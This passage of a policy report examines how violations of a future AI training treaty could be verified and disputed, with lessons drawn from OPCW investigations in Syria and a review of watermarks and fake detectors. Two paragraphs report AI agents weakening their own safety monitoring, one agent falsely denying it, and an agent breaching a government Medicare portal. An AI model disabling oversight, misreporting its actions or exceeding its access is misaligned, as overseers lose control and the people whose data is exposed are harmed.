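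The chips could produce the most detailed records. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, and that software can hold a private key, a secret number used to sign messages. After each job the chip could sign a certificate recording, for instance, that a particular model came from particular code and data. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the certificate came from that chip and that nobody has altered it since. Inspectors could also repeat random segments of a declared training run on separate machines that they trust and see whether they get roughly the same result. Power sensors would help show whether the site did more computing than its owner declared.

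Companies and governments would not hand over their models for testing, since a stolen model is very valuable. Baker and colleagues therefore want the tests to run inside protected computers that release very little, perhaps only a pass or a fail. The UK AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with the AI company Anthropic. This approach protects secrets, but it would also make a "fail" easy for a denial campaign to attack, because almost nobody outside the inspectorate could see the data behind it.

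Much of this equipment does not exist yet, or is not secure enough to rely on. Hardware security has a poor record (in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module), and experts rarely get to test AI chips before companies sell them. Flaws in a chip's hardware usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues think states could become confident in verification after much more research. A treaty signed before then would rest mostly on evidence from people and intelligence agencies, which is the easiest kind to dispute.

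### An accusation, step by step

Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁷ operations (a one followed by 27 zeros). One member country has declared a data centre with 100,000 chips and says the site runs chatbots for paying customers. If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the site could reach the limit in about 116 days. A rival government accuses the country of using the site for an undeclared training run that lasted 150 days.

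| Evidence | Who holds it | Strength by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Governments and commercial satellite companies | Good for the size of the site, poor for what happens inside |
| Power use | The operator and the electricity supplier, or inspectors if they have their own meters | Good for the total amount of computing, within a margin of error |
| Chip records | Manufacturers, dealers, customs officers and the buyer | Good for how many chips the site could hold |
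| Inspections | The treaty's inspectors | Good for the equipment present that day, weaker on past use |
| Signed logs | The operator, with a copy for inspectors if the treaty requires it | Potentially the best evidence of what ran and when |
| Whistleblowers | Individual employees | Best for who gave the order, hard to check |

**Detection.** The accused country would have little reason to call the satellite images fake. Because it had declared the building, it could accept the images as genuine and deny that they proved anything. A forger might have more success framing an innocent country, by adding a second hall or a row of cooling units to an image of its data centre. The altered image of a radar base in the *Tehran Times* shows how widely such a forgery can spread in a few hours. But the next satellite pass would show no second hall, and the country could not have removed one in the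 meantime. Governments with their own satellites would know within days that the image was false. Others could buy a new image, unless companies had restricted their sharpest ones, as they did in the Iran war.

A country could dispute power readings without claiming that anybody had faked the meter. Running at full load for 150 days, the site could have done about 130 per cent of the computing that the treaty allows in a single training run. Suppose the declared chatbot work accounts for 20 per cent of the limit, leaving 110 per cent unexplained. If the estimate of total computing could be 10 per cent too high or too low, the unexplained part is between 97 and 123 per cent of the limit, and an honest analyst could not rule out that the country had complied. With an error of 5 per cent, the range is 103 to 116 per cent, all of it above the limit. The country could therefore hire an expert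 to argue, perhaps sincerely, that the error was 10 per cent rather than 5. Even a total above the limit would not by itself show that the work was a single run, or that it was training at all.

A forged reading could make a compliant site look busier than it was. The operator's electricity bills and the supplier's records would contradict it, although a country that treats its power grid as a military secret might not want to publish them.

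Chip records show the most computing the site could have done, but a government can dismiss records that come from a rival country's companies. China could call the sales records of Nvidia, the American company that leads the chip market, an American invention, and Washington could likewise dismiss Huawei's. A forged invoice would be more dangerous to an innocent country than a forged picture of a building, because it could be used to attribute 50,000 chips to that country without giving an address. Inspectors can count the chips at a known site, but they can't visit every warehouse to show that the others don't exist. Iraq was in this position in 2003, when it could not document all the weapons it had destroyed.

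Inspectors who arrive after a training run has ended would find the same chips doing other work, and unlike a chemical plant, the data center would hold no traces for a laboratory to find. Their count of the equipment would still be valuable, and so would any copy of the trained model. The accused country could allege that the inspectors had come to steal trade secrets, which is a reasonable fear and would persuade other countries with AI companies. Host countries escort nuclear inspectors for this reason. Somebody could also use AI to write a fake draft of the inspectors' report in the right bureaucratic style, and circulate it to clear a country that had broken the treaty or incriminate one that had complied.

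The signed logs would be the hardest evidence to forge, because AI can quickly write a long, convincing log but cannot produce a valid signature without the key. A log that showed an illegal run, signed by the accused country's own chips and lodged with inspectors at the time, would be very hard to explain away. The country would have to claim that somebody had stolen the keys, or that the chip's manufacturer had built in a hidden way to forge signatures. People who know the subject could find this believable, because hardware has had flaws before and the chips might well come from a company in the accuser's country. The claim could also be true, since a thief with the keys could make an innocent country appear to have signed a log of an illegal run. Inspectors would therefore need a chain of custody for the keys as well as for the logs.

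A campaigner could also exploit the limits of signatures. A signature shows that a file has not changed since a particular key signed it, but not that the file is complete. Most people will never check one, so an unsigned "leaked log" on social media could look real to them even though experts would discount it.

A whistleblower could supply evidence that technical monitoring can't, such as the name of the minister who ordered the training run. The accused government could call her a spy or a disgruntled former employee, deny that she had ever worked there, or put her colleagues on television to contradict her. The medics of Douma show how unreliable such testimony is when the state can threaten the witnesses. An AI-generated engineer with a cloned voice could just as easily accuse an innocent country, and an anonymous video would look much the same whether the engineer was real or not. Inspectors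 could meet a real engineer in private. Baker and colleagues want whistleblowing to be confidential and narrow in scope, which protects both secrets and people but means the public has to trust the inspectors.

As in the earlier probability example, additional evidence strengthens a case only if it is independent. Meter readings, chip counts and logs that all come from the operator count as one source. A reading from the inspectors' own meter, a count by inspectors and a statement from an engineer are closer to three independent sources.

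Attribution in Syria meant establishing which army had dropped the cylinder. Under an AI treaty, the accused country might admit that the run happened but blame a company, or a customer who had rented the chips. The excuse is plausible because renting is common. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese organisations can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne. A run on one country's territory may belong to another country's company, and a false customer name could shift blame to a government that knew nothing about it.

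Baker and colleagues suggest a duty to report violations. A cloud company or host government should notice a violation on its own premises before foreign inspectors do, so if it stays silent, others may presume it was complicit. The rule is practical because others would have to show only that no report was made, not that anyone gave secret orders. But it would also punish a government that was merely slow or incompetent.

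A government accused of a violation could even blame the AI. In October 2026 OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied it (ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). The excuse would fail for a five-month run on 100,000 chips, because someone would notice the cost, but it would be harder to dismiss for a shorter run or for missing logs.

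When findings are ambiguous, Baker and colleagues would have inspectors escalate gradually. They could ask for clarification, open a focused investigation, demand more intrusive checks in a limited area, call for a temporary halt in the chips' use, or impose partial penalties. Each stage gives an innocent country a chance to clear itself, but it also gives a guilty one more time. Other countries could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in nuclear non-proliferation, but this works only if the treaty defines cooperation in advance.

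Baker and colleagues do not discuss which organisation should do the checking, and that choice could matter more than the quality of the sensors. If the treaty had only two members, the accuser and the accused would be the only judges, as in the commission that failed to settle the dispute over the Russian missile. If cases went to the Security Council, China and the United States, the two countries best able to train a model above the limit, could each veto a finding against itself. A body that decided by a two-thirds majority, as the OPCW does, would avoid the veto but leave the decision to governments that have no large data centres and no engineers who can read the logs.

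Governments could punish a violation by imposing sanctions, cutting off chip exports, or declaring that they no longer feel bound by the limit. Speed matters more than it did in Syria. The OPCW took three years after Douma to suspend Syria's voting rights, and after three years the model at issue would probably be out of date and copies of it could be anywhere. A temporary halt is the only penalty that could arrive in time, but it is also the one a false accuser would most want. At $30,000 a chip, the site cost about $3 billion. If the chips last five years, a month's halt wastes about $50 million of their value, which is much less serious than losing a month in a race with a rival. A government that could cause such a halt with a forged log and a few weeks of confusion would have good reason to try.

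### How this differs from a gas attack

The gas attack in Douma left bodies and witnesses, including hospital workers who had washed the patients. An illegal AI training run might hurt nobody at the time and would not be visible from the street, so whoever denied it would not have to explain any deaths. They could say that the chips had been used to forecast the weather, and most people would find the subject too dull to question the claim. A violation measured in operations per second would probably move the public even less than the gas attacks did.

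Outsiders would also be less able to help. After Douma, journalists and volunteers could study the videos at home, measure the crater in the photographs and publish their reasoning for others to challenge. In an AI case, the best evidence would belong to companies or intelligence agencies, which both have reasons to withhold it. The closest precedent is the missile dispute, in which the American proof stayed secret. The lack of public material would also give deniers less to work with, since bloggers would have no hospital scene to examine and fewer odd details to support a claim of staging. But they could still attack the inspectors' competence and loyalties without seeing any of the files.

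In other respects, AI inspectors would have an advantage. A gas attack is over in minutes, and the accused may control the site long before inspectors reach it, as in Douma. A large training run lasts for months in a building that is easy to find, so inspectors might arrive while it was still going on. They also would not have to depend on the accused to preserve the evidence if copies of the chips' logs were sent off-site as they were made. Syria could blame an airstrike for the loss of two gas cylinders, but a country could not use that excuse for missing logs if another country already had copies.

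Some of the evidence would also be repeatable, unlike the samples from Khan Sheikhoun, which nobody could go back and collect again. Declared training can be rerun on neutral machines, with observers from both sides, and should give about the same result each time. There is no equivalent test for an undeclared run that the accused country says never took place.

### Three partial tests

Smuggling has already tested the reliability of chip records. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and in May 2025 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting them. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate hearing that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that the company had complied with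 export controls, and a Justice Department official had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia, Newsweek reported.

The manufacturer had the best sales records, but it also had a commercial interest in believing that its customers were who they claimed to be. It may also not have known where its chips ended up, since a sales record ends at the sale. This is why Baker and colleagues want inspectors to check the location and owner of randomly sampled chips from the factory until their destruction. Smuggling disputes also raise a problem of attribution, because finding restricted chips in a Chinese data centre would not show whether officials had arranged the purchase or a dealer had acted for profit.

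Recent incidents with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, give some indication of how quickly outsiders learn what happened inside a company. OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one, an agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data in June, and nobody told the government until September (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). Unlike the Syrian government, OpenAI admitted what had happened, and the story came from its own records. But Australia still got the facts about three months late, even though the company was based in an allied country and had strong legal reasons to be careful. A company in an adversary country, under a government that did not want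 the facts known, might take much longer. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing would carry only what each government chose to report.

The strike on the school in Minab in February 2026 comes closest to testing the pledge on human control. AI's role in the strike is still unclear. The American military was using Maven, Palantir's targeting system, which reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played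 (The Next Web, 2026).

In this case there were bodies, a crater and satellite pictures, but they could not show whether a person had enough control over the decision to satisfy a rule on human control. An officer is "involved" in the decision whether they spend a few seconds reading a machine's recommendation or an hour checking it before approving the target. The difference would show, if anywhere, in the targeting system's records of what it recommended, what the officer opened, and how long passed before the approval. The Pentagon has those records, but the company that built the model apparently does not.

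## Which ways of protecting investigations have worked?

Since 2013, investigators, governments and volunteers have tried many ways of protecting findings from denial campaigns. Whether a measure worked depends on its goal, which may be to help a finding withstand attempts to disprove it, to convince people or governments that doubted the violation, or to bring consequences for the violator, such as a lost vote, sanctions or an arrest.

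Changes in belief are the hardest to judge, because no poll seems to have questioned the same people before and after an OPCW report. The record is clearer on whether investigations survived and whether they led to consequences.

| Measure | Did the finding survive? | Did beliefs change? | Did consequences follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution by a body without a veto | Yes | Not in Moscow, unknown elsewhere | Yes, Syria lost its OPCW vote |
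| Chain of custody and separate laboratories | Yes | Unknown | Only through the findings they supported |
| Testing the staging claim | Yes | Unknown, though Russia changed its arguments | Only through the findings it supported |
| Open-source investigation | Mostly | Unknown | None directly |
| Archives | Yes, so far | Unknown | They helped to start criminal cases |
| Safe recording and witness protection | Partly, at the price of lost testimony | Unknown | Too early to tell |
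| Early release of intelligence in 2022 | Yes, on the main point | Some allies, late | It did not deter the invasion |
| Prosecution | Not yet tested at trial | Unknown | Arrests and charges, 13 years late |
| Building trust in inspectors | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| US counter-disinformation offices | Not their job | No good evidence | The US government closed them |

### Moving attribution away from the veto

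OPCW members created the Investigation and Identification Team after Russia's veto had ended the earlier mechanism. Russia could not veto the team, so it opposed the team's funding, but in November 2018 the members voted 99 to 27 for a budget that included it. The team started work in June 2019 and had published five reports by January 2026. It blamed the Syrian armed forces in four of them and the Islamic State in one, for a 2015 attack on the town of Marea. The finding against the Islamic State makes it harder to argue that the team existed only to incriminate Assad.

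The team cannot convict anyone or formally declare that a state has broken the Convention. It establishes facts on "reasonable grounds", a standard of proof that international fact-finding bodies use and that is lower than a criminal court's. Governments vote only on the response, so none of them had to approve a finding before the OPCW published it. The team's first report, in April 2020, led to the deadline that Syria missed and then to Syria's suspension a year later.

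The attribution team had limited access to evidence. OPCW (2026) concluded that a Syrian helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on Kafr Zeita, a town north of the city of Hama, on 1 October 2016, injuring at least 35 people. The Fact-Finding Mission confirmed the use of chlorine in January 2022, and the attribution team opened its own inquiry in March 2024. The team could not compel anyone to hand over evidence, and Assad's government kept it out of the country. The new government let it in, but by then the team judged that a visit to the damaged site would add little. Its report may help a prosecutor, but it came out more than nine years after the attack, too late to affect the government it blamed.

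Governments also bypassed the Security Council to gather criminal evidence. Syria never joined the International Criminal Court, and Russia and China vetoed a referral to it in 2014, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Twelve Years On*. In 2016 the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, created a body to collect and preserve evidence of crimes in Syria. Open Society Justice Initiative's *The OPCW Provides the Next Opening for States to Advance Accountability* notes that this body can investigate but not prosecute. The body supports national prosecutors, and the OPCW team must share information with it.

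### Keeping hold of the evidence

The gas cylinder from Kafr Zeita still exists because the Fact-Finding Mission obtained it in April 2017 and the OPCW has stored it on its own premises ever since. The two cylinders from Douma stayed in Syria's custody and are gone. More than seven years after the Kafr Zeita attack, the attribution team could take 12 new samples from the cylinder's metal and paint. It sent samples to several laboratories and hired nine outside experts who had not worked on the case before, so no single careless or corrupt analyst could have produced the result.

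The OPCW team keeps its files on computers with no outside connection, and the system logs every access and transfer in a record that users cannot alter. These precautions protect evidence only after it arrives. Other people held the Kafr Zeita cylinder for the first six months, and no later procedure can make up for that gap in custody. The team had to rely on photographs from the day after the attack and on chemical traces that would have been very hard to fake.

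The secrecy that protects investigations also makes them harder for the public to trust. The team gives most of what outsiders send it the OPCW's highest secrecy grade, and the published report blacks out the names of commanders and even that of the president who fled in December 2024. Readers who already distrust the OPCW therefore can't check much of the case for themselves.

### Testing the accused state's story

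Assad's officials had long said that his opponents staged such attacks, and the Kafr Zeita team treated this as one of several possible explanations. It considered two versions. In one, somebody released gas and planted a used cylinder to blame the government. In the other, nobody released gas, and people pretended to be ill beside an empty cylinder.

The team then asked what each version of events would have required. Photographs from the next day show red-brown metal in the cylinder's broken valve. Chlorine gas produces this colour and further corrosion soon covers it, so nobody could have reused a cylinder from an older attack. The munition's design was also new in October 2016. Syrian forces later used it repeatedly, but a forger at the time would more likely have copied a weapon people already associated with them. Dropping the cylinder by hand from the valley's ridge would not explain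 the damage either, because the ridge was only 20 to 30 metres high and the damage implied a much faster impact.

The team also asked Syria and other governments for evidence of staging, such as satellite images or intercepted messages, but received none. If it had listed only the evidence for its own conclusion, the accused could have said that nobody had looked into that possibility.

The method is slow, though. Answering a one-sentence claim of staging took 22 months in this case and a report of more than 80 pages, which few people outside foreign ministries will read. The method probably does more to reassure governments that are willing to look at evidence than to persuade the public. Russia responded to the earlier Douma report by attacking the team's right to exist without disputing its detailed findings, which suggests that careful testing at least closed off some arguments.

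### Publishing before the inspectors

Open-source investigation, which uses public material such as videos, satellite images and flight records, was much faster. On 11 April 2018, four days after the Douma attack, the investigative group Bellingcat published its first survey of the evidence. It used videos and photographs to work out roughly when and where the attack happened and how many people had died. It tentatively concluded that a helicopter from the Dumayr air base had dropped a gas cylinder, most likely filled with chlorine. The *New York Times* published a visual reconstruction in June. The Fact-Finding Mission published its final report more than eight months later, and the attribution team also traced the helicopter to Dumayr nearly five years after the attack.

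That agreement is good evidence that volunteers can get the essentials right. But they had no samples, so they could not have determined which chemical killed people. Critics also pointed out that Bellingcat had taken money from the National Endowment for Democracy, which the US Congress funds. The funding does not make the analysis wrong, and anyone could check the videos, but it gave people who distrusted Washington a reason not to check them.

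CSIS says open-source work helped counter Russian disinformation about Douma because policymakers could cite it while the inspectors were working. Nobody has measured whether the work also persuaded people who were not already inclined to believe it.

### Archives and safe recording

Public footage can disappear, as it did in 2017 when YouTube's automated system for finding extremist material removed many videos of the Syrian war, including some that documented attacks on civilians. The Syrian Archive, which activists founded in 2014, was already copying and cataloguing such footage. In October 2020 it joined two other organisations in a criminal complaint to German prosecutors over the sarin attacks on Ghouta and Khan Sheikhoun.

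Video has also held up in court. In 2017 a Stockholm court gave a former Syrian rebel a life sentence for his part in shooting seven captured soldiers, which a member of his group had filmed. He said that a rebel court had sentenced the soldiers after a trial. Prosecutors used dated social media posts to show that the group killed them about two days after their capture, too soon for a fair trial. The footage mattered because other records established its date. For the same reason, archives need to save the surrounding information as well as the picture. A copy made after publication cannot show what happened to the file before then.

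Alimardani and Rigot want protection to start earlier, when a witness picks up a phone to record. They recommend apps such as ProofMode and Tella, which let people encrypt a recording and control the identifying data attached to it. They also recommend messaging apps that work without the internet, and archives with copies in several places. They argue that a fake needs to last only for an "interval of doubt", so evidence should include proof of its authenticity before anyone challenges it. They give no figures on how often such recordings have survived a challenge. Verification can also conflict with protecting witnesses, since details such as time and place that help an investigator verify a video may help a police officer at a checkpoint find the person who filmed it.

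The OPCW team faced the same conflict with witnesses. It used information only with people's consent, paid nobody, and did not approach potential witnesses if it had reason to think that contact would endanger them. These rules probably kept people safe, but they also reduced the testimony it could collect. They created an imbalance in Douma, where Syrian television showed the faces of witnesses whom officers had coerced, while the people who told inspectors about the gas stayed anonymous.

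### Prosecution

Criminal cases have only recently reached people close to Assad. Lebanese officers arrested Bassam al-Hassan, a Syrian general, north of Beirut in November 2026, and Lebanon sent him to France on 2 December, according to Naharnet's *Former Assad aide detained in France over 2013 chemical attack* (2026). Arab News' *French prosecutors charge former Assad general with war crimes* (2026) reports that he had headed the security and military office at the presidential palace. He also served as a link between the palace and the research centre that developed Syria's chemical weapons, according to Israel National News' *France charges former top Assad adviser with war crimes over chemical attacks* (2026). On 3 December the French authorities charged him with complicity in war crimes and crimes against humanity over the August 2013 attacks.

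The case began with a complaint in 2021 by a French-Syrian woman and the Syrian Center for Media and Freedom of Expression, which did not need approval from the General Assembly, the OPCW or the Security Council. Euronews' *L'ex-général syrien Bassam al-Hassan mis en examen en France* (2026) reports that al-Hassan was placed under formal investigation, which may end without a trial. Defence lawyers have yet to challenge the evidence in court, which will be a harder test than any vote in The Hague was. Arrest also depended on luck and politics, since al-Hassan went to Lebanon and Assad went to Moscow.

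A rushed trial can do more harm than a late one. In August, a court in Damascus sentenced Assad's cousin Atef Najib to death for crimes unrelated to chemical weapons. Observers from the Syria Justice and Accountability Center who watched the proceedings reported testimony that did not connect Najib to the charges, and a defence lawyer who was neither able nor willing to contest the case properly (Jamaica Gleaner's *Former President Assad sentenced to death in absentia for war crimes* (2026)). Abdulghany (2026), in *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use*, argues that Syrian prosecutors should bring chemical weapons charges only if they can identify a specific incident and evidence. Someone who worked in the weapons programme did not necessarily take part in an attack. Syria also needs a law under which to charge people, and as of July 2025 it had not passed the criminal legislation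 that the Chemical Weapons Convention requires.

### Warning in advance

In the months before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the United States and Britain published an unusual amount of intelligence. They described the build-up of troops, the likely routes of attack and a plan to install a pro-Russian government in Kyiv. On 3 February American officials said that Russia was preparing a fake video of a Ukrainian attack, with corpses and actors playing mourners.

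Events confirmed the main claim, but not every detail. On 18 February the Russian-backed separatist leaders in eastern Ukraine released urgent appeals for civilians to evacuate. The recordings were two days old, according to data in the files. Officials had briefed allies that the attack might come on 16 February, but it came later, and the video with the actors never appeared. The warning may have made the video useless, or the intelligence may have been wrong. The public evidence does not show which.

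The disclosures had an uneven effect on beliefs. French military intelligence doubted that Russia would attempt a full invasion, and the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when it began. After the invasion, Western governments agreed on heavy sanctions within days. The disclosures may have helped, because officials had spent weeks preparing the measures and few people in Europe believed Russia's pretexts. But the invasion itself would have had much the same effect. The warnings did not deter Vladimir Putin, who evidently thought the war was worth the consequences.

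Early release also looks uncomfortably like Russia's repeated warnings that Syrian rebels were about to stage chemical attacks. When a reporter asked the State Department for proof of the plan for a fake video, its spokesman offered only the fact that the government had declassified the claim. For an outsider, the only good way to tell the two kinds of warning apart was the past record of the people making them, and many people still remembered the false American claims about Iraq's weapons.

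CSIS recommends declassifying intelligence faster where this would not harm national security. Faster declassification would have helped in the missile dispute, in which the United States waited more than four years to explain its accusation. But declassified intelligence can reveal how an agency got it, and an agency that publishes early will sometimes publish mistakes.

### Unproven and abandoned measures

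Stewart proposed the slower remedy of building trust in the inspectors themselves. Inspectors would explain the basis of their expertise, be open about possible biases, admit and correct mistakes, and form relationships with communities that know little about their work. Her theory is that trust spreads through networks, because people tend to trust those whom their friends and colleagues trust. She cites as a model the centre she then directed at Sandia, which brings together experts from countries that do not usually cooperate. She gives no measurements of whether such work made anyone more willing to accept a finding, and she concedes that it would not solve disinformation.

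The OPCW leaks would have been a good test of her advice. An organisation following it might have published the dissenters' technical objections itself, alongside its answers, before WikiLeaks could present them as a secret. The OPCW instead set up an inquiry, which concluded that the two men had breached confidentiality and misrepresented their roles. Both conclusions may be right, but they did not address the men's objections about the cylinders. The detailed technical answer came later. Full openness, however, would have exposed confidential material from witnesses and governments.

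The United States has given up one of its own measures, the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked and exposed foreign propaganda. Congress let the Center's legal authority expire in December 2024, and in April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the smaller office that had replaced it. He said that it had censored Americans and wasted their money, which former staff denied. Attorney General Pam Bondi also disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence in February 2025.

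It is hard to say how much was lost when the offices closed, because there is little evidence of what they achieved. The Global Engagement Center had published rebuttals of the Russian story about Ukrainian laboratories, but official rebuttals of that story had convinced few doubters. Three years later the head of US intelligence revived part of it, and an office inside the same government could hardly have contradicted her in public. Inspectors or investigators who depend on one government for their jobs are weak protection against that government's false claims, whether the subject is biology or a future AI agreement.

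### What an AI agreement could copy

A permanent team of investigators could arrive while a suspicious training run was still going on. The improvised teams in Syria had to negotiate a mandate first, and then lost it when Russia refused to renew it. An AI team would need a mandate with no expiry date, and a budget and appointments that no single member could block. World Trade Organization members had agreed that no country could block a ruling alone, but the United States refused to approve new judges for the appeals body, which stopped working in December 2019.

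Countries would also fear, with reason, that some inspectors were spies. In 1999 American officials admitted that US intelligence agents had worked under cover of the UN weapons inspections in Iraq, as Saddam Hussein's government had complained. A similar scandal in a data centre could end an AI agreement, because the secrets inside are worth far more to a rival than the layout of an Iraqi barracks. Teams drawn from different regions would reduce the risk but not remove it. The Kafr Zeita team included staff from all of the OPCW's regional groups.

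**Agreed standards of evidence.** The "reasonable grounds" standard worked for the OPCW partly because other international inquiries already used it. An AI agreement could go further and fix in advance how large an error inspectors should assume when they estimate computing from power use. A hired expert could then no longer cast doubt on a violation by arguing for a larger error. But countries could cheat within the agreed margin. If the limit were 10²⁷ operations and inspectors had to allow for a 10 per cent error, a country could train a model almost 10 per cent over the limit without penalty. A stricter rule would catch that country but would also condemn some compliant countries whose meters read high. The standard would need frequent revision as chips changed, and a government under suspicion could use each revision to try to weaken it.

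Assad's government kept the attribution team out for more than five years without any additional penalty. Under a treaty, a country that turns inspectors away could instead automatically lose a right, such as its vote or its right to import advanced chips, until it lets them in.

A rule that punishes countries for refusing inspection can also punish innocent ones, which may refuse in order to protect trade secrets. Suppose, to use invented figures, that rivals accuse 100 countries over time and 20 of them are guilty. If 18 of the guilty countries and 16 of the 80 innocent ones refuse inspection, the rule punishes 34 countries, 16 of them wrongly. If inspectors could only run agreed tests and take away a pass or a fail, perhaps only four innocent countries would still refuse, and the rule would punish 22 countries, four of them wrongly. The rule becomes much fairer when inspection methods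 let honest countries accept inspection without revealing trade secrets, so such methods are part of the penalty's design.

The penalty should also be easy to lift. Syria got its OPCW vote back after it opened its hidden sites, and by September 2026 the organisation had confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). The change of government was the main reason for this progress, but members also had something to offer in return because they could reverse the sanction.

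Inspectors could publish interim findings within days, listing what they had confirmed, what they had ruled out and what they were still checking. This would give journalists and undecided governments something to cite while the accused government was putting out its own versions. The OPCW published an interim report on Douma three months after the attack. It ruled out nerve agents, described traces of chlorinated chemicals and said that analysis was continuing. The dissenters later used the differences between that report, its drafts and the final version as evidence of tampering. When inspectors publish interim findings, they should therefore explain which parts may change and why.

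Governments could be tempted to punish a country based on an interim finding. If inspectors published whenever they were 80 per cent sure, and their confidence was accurate, one accusation in five would be wrong. That error rate might be tolerable for a short halt in the use of the suspected chips, with compensation if the country turned out to be innocent, but it would be reckless to launch air strikes on that basis. Even a short halt could encourage false accusations, because compensation would not make up for the time the accused country lost.

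**Votes that one state cannot block.** The OPCW's two-thirds voting rule is the measure that has most clearly led to consequences. Russia stayed in the organisation after losing the 2018 and 2021 votes, so being outvoted does not always drive a powerful state out. An AI agreement could go further by copying the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule for challenge inspections, which go ahead unless a three-quarters vote stops them. It could also require the inspectors' report to be published automatically, without a vote.

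The United States and China might refuse to sign on these terms, and an agreement without them would not limit much. Twenty friendly governments in a treaty of thirty could also penalise a rival on weak evidence, and a small country with few allies would be the easiest target. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, handles a similar problem by requiring some decisions to have a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing countries and other countries. Under an AI agreement, the two groups could be countries with large data centres and countries without them. No country could then block a finding alone, and a finding against a country with large data centres would need the support of most of its peers. If only a handful of countries had large data centres, however, two or three acting together could block findings against each other, as a veto would allow.

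## Do labels, detectors and corrections work against AI-made fakes?

Inspectors can take years to establish what happened in an attack, while a false video of it can spread within an hour. Technology companies, social media platforms and lawmakers have developed quicker tools against fakes. Some record where a file came from, some search a picture for traces of AI, and others warn viewers or take posts down. Tests in 2025 and 2026 had discouraging results, especially for footage of war.

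### Signed files

Provenance data is information stored in a file about where the file came from and how people edited it. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include camera makers, AI companies and news agencies. The data can include the camera model, the editing software or the AI system that generated the file, according to a *Washington Post* report in the AI Incident Database.

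Under the standard, the camera or program computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the image. It puts the hash in a record with the other details and signs the record with a private key, as an AI chip could sign its logs. An editing program can later add its own signed record, and anyone with the matching public keys can check the whole sequence.

As with those logs, a valid signature proves only that the file has not changed since it was signed. A camera will also sign a picture of a staged scene. If a resident of Douma had filmed the gas cylinder on the bed with such a camera, the signature would have rebutted a claim that AI made the video, but not Nebenzia's claim that somebody had put the cylinder there. The equipment can fail too. In 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a user showed that it would sign a picture it had not taken.

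The data is also easy to lose. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) point out in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* that screenshots remove it, as do some platforms when a user uploads a file. In autumn 2025 Indicator, a publication about digital deception, put 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on five platforms, which labelled only 169. It repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 new files. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67 per cent each. YouTube labelled about half, TikTok a third and Instagram 15 out of 105.

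Better coordination could fix some of these failures. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, reports that Meta's AI marks its images in a part of the file that Instagram reads but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube do not. A leading figure in C2PA also told Indicator that many platforms read the data without showing it to users. Coordination would not help against a government that makes its fakes with a generator that adds no mark.

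### Watermarks

An invisible watermark is a pattern that an AI system adds to a picture's pixels. People cannot see it, but software that knows the pattern can find it. Google puts a watermark called SynthID in images from its own AI. Because the pattern is in the pixels, it can survive a screenshot that would remove signed data, and Google designed it to withstand cropping and compression. Heavier editing can weaken such watermarks, and researchers have removed some by rebuilding the picture with a second AI model.

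Watermarks have exposed some carelessly made fakes. SynthID helped fact-checkers show that the *Tehran Times* image of a wrecked radar was fake. In 2025, supporters of Iran shared fake videos of missile strikes on Tel Aviv that still carried the visible mark of Veo, Google's video generator. The uploaders had probably forgotten about the mark, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

But a watermark does not prove that an event was invented. In March 2026, AFP fact-checkers found a SynthID watermark in a sharp photograph of a pilot in Kuwait, where local forces had mistakenly shot down three American warplanes (Al-Monitor, 2026). They also found an earlier, blurry version of the picture that seemed genuine, a video of the same scene, and satellite images that confirmed the location. Somebody had apparently used Google's AI to sharpen a real photograph. Someone who wanted to discredit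 a genuine picture could do this on purpose and circulate the marked copy.

A missing watermark proves even less, because many generators don't add one that outsiders can check. In August 2026 Indicator reported that it had found detectors for only six of thirteen companies and had fooled all but one of those detectors.

### Detection software

Other detectors work without the cooperation of whoever made the fake. Some look for statistical traces in the pixels, some look for unnatural changes between frames, and some use an AI model to assess whether the scene looks plausible.

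Detectors do well on the collections of clips that researchers usually test them on, and badly on war footage. Liang and colleagues, whose fake crisis videos often fooled human reviewers, also ran seven established detectors on them. The detectors had scored between 67.6 and 98.6 per cent on public test sets, but averaged between 43.9 and 57.3 per cent on the crisis videos, where 50 per cent is no better than guessing. AI models specially trained to spot fakes caught 46 per cent of the crisis videos at first, but 1.4 per cent after the researchers simulated what happens to a video as people share it on social media.

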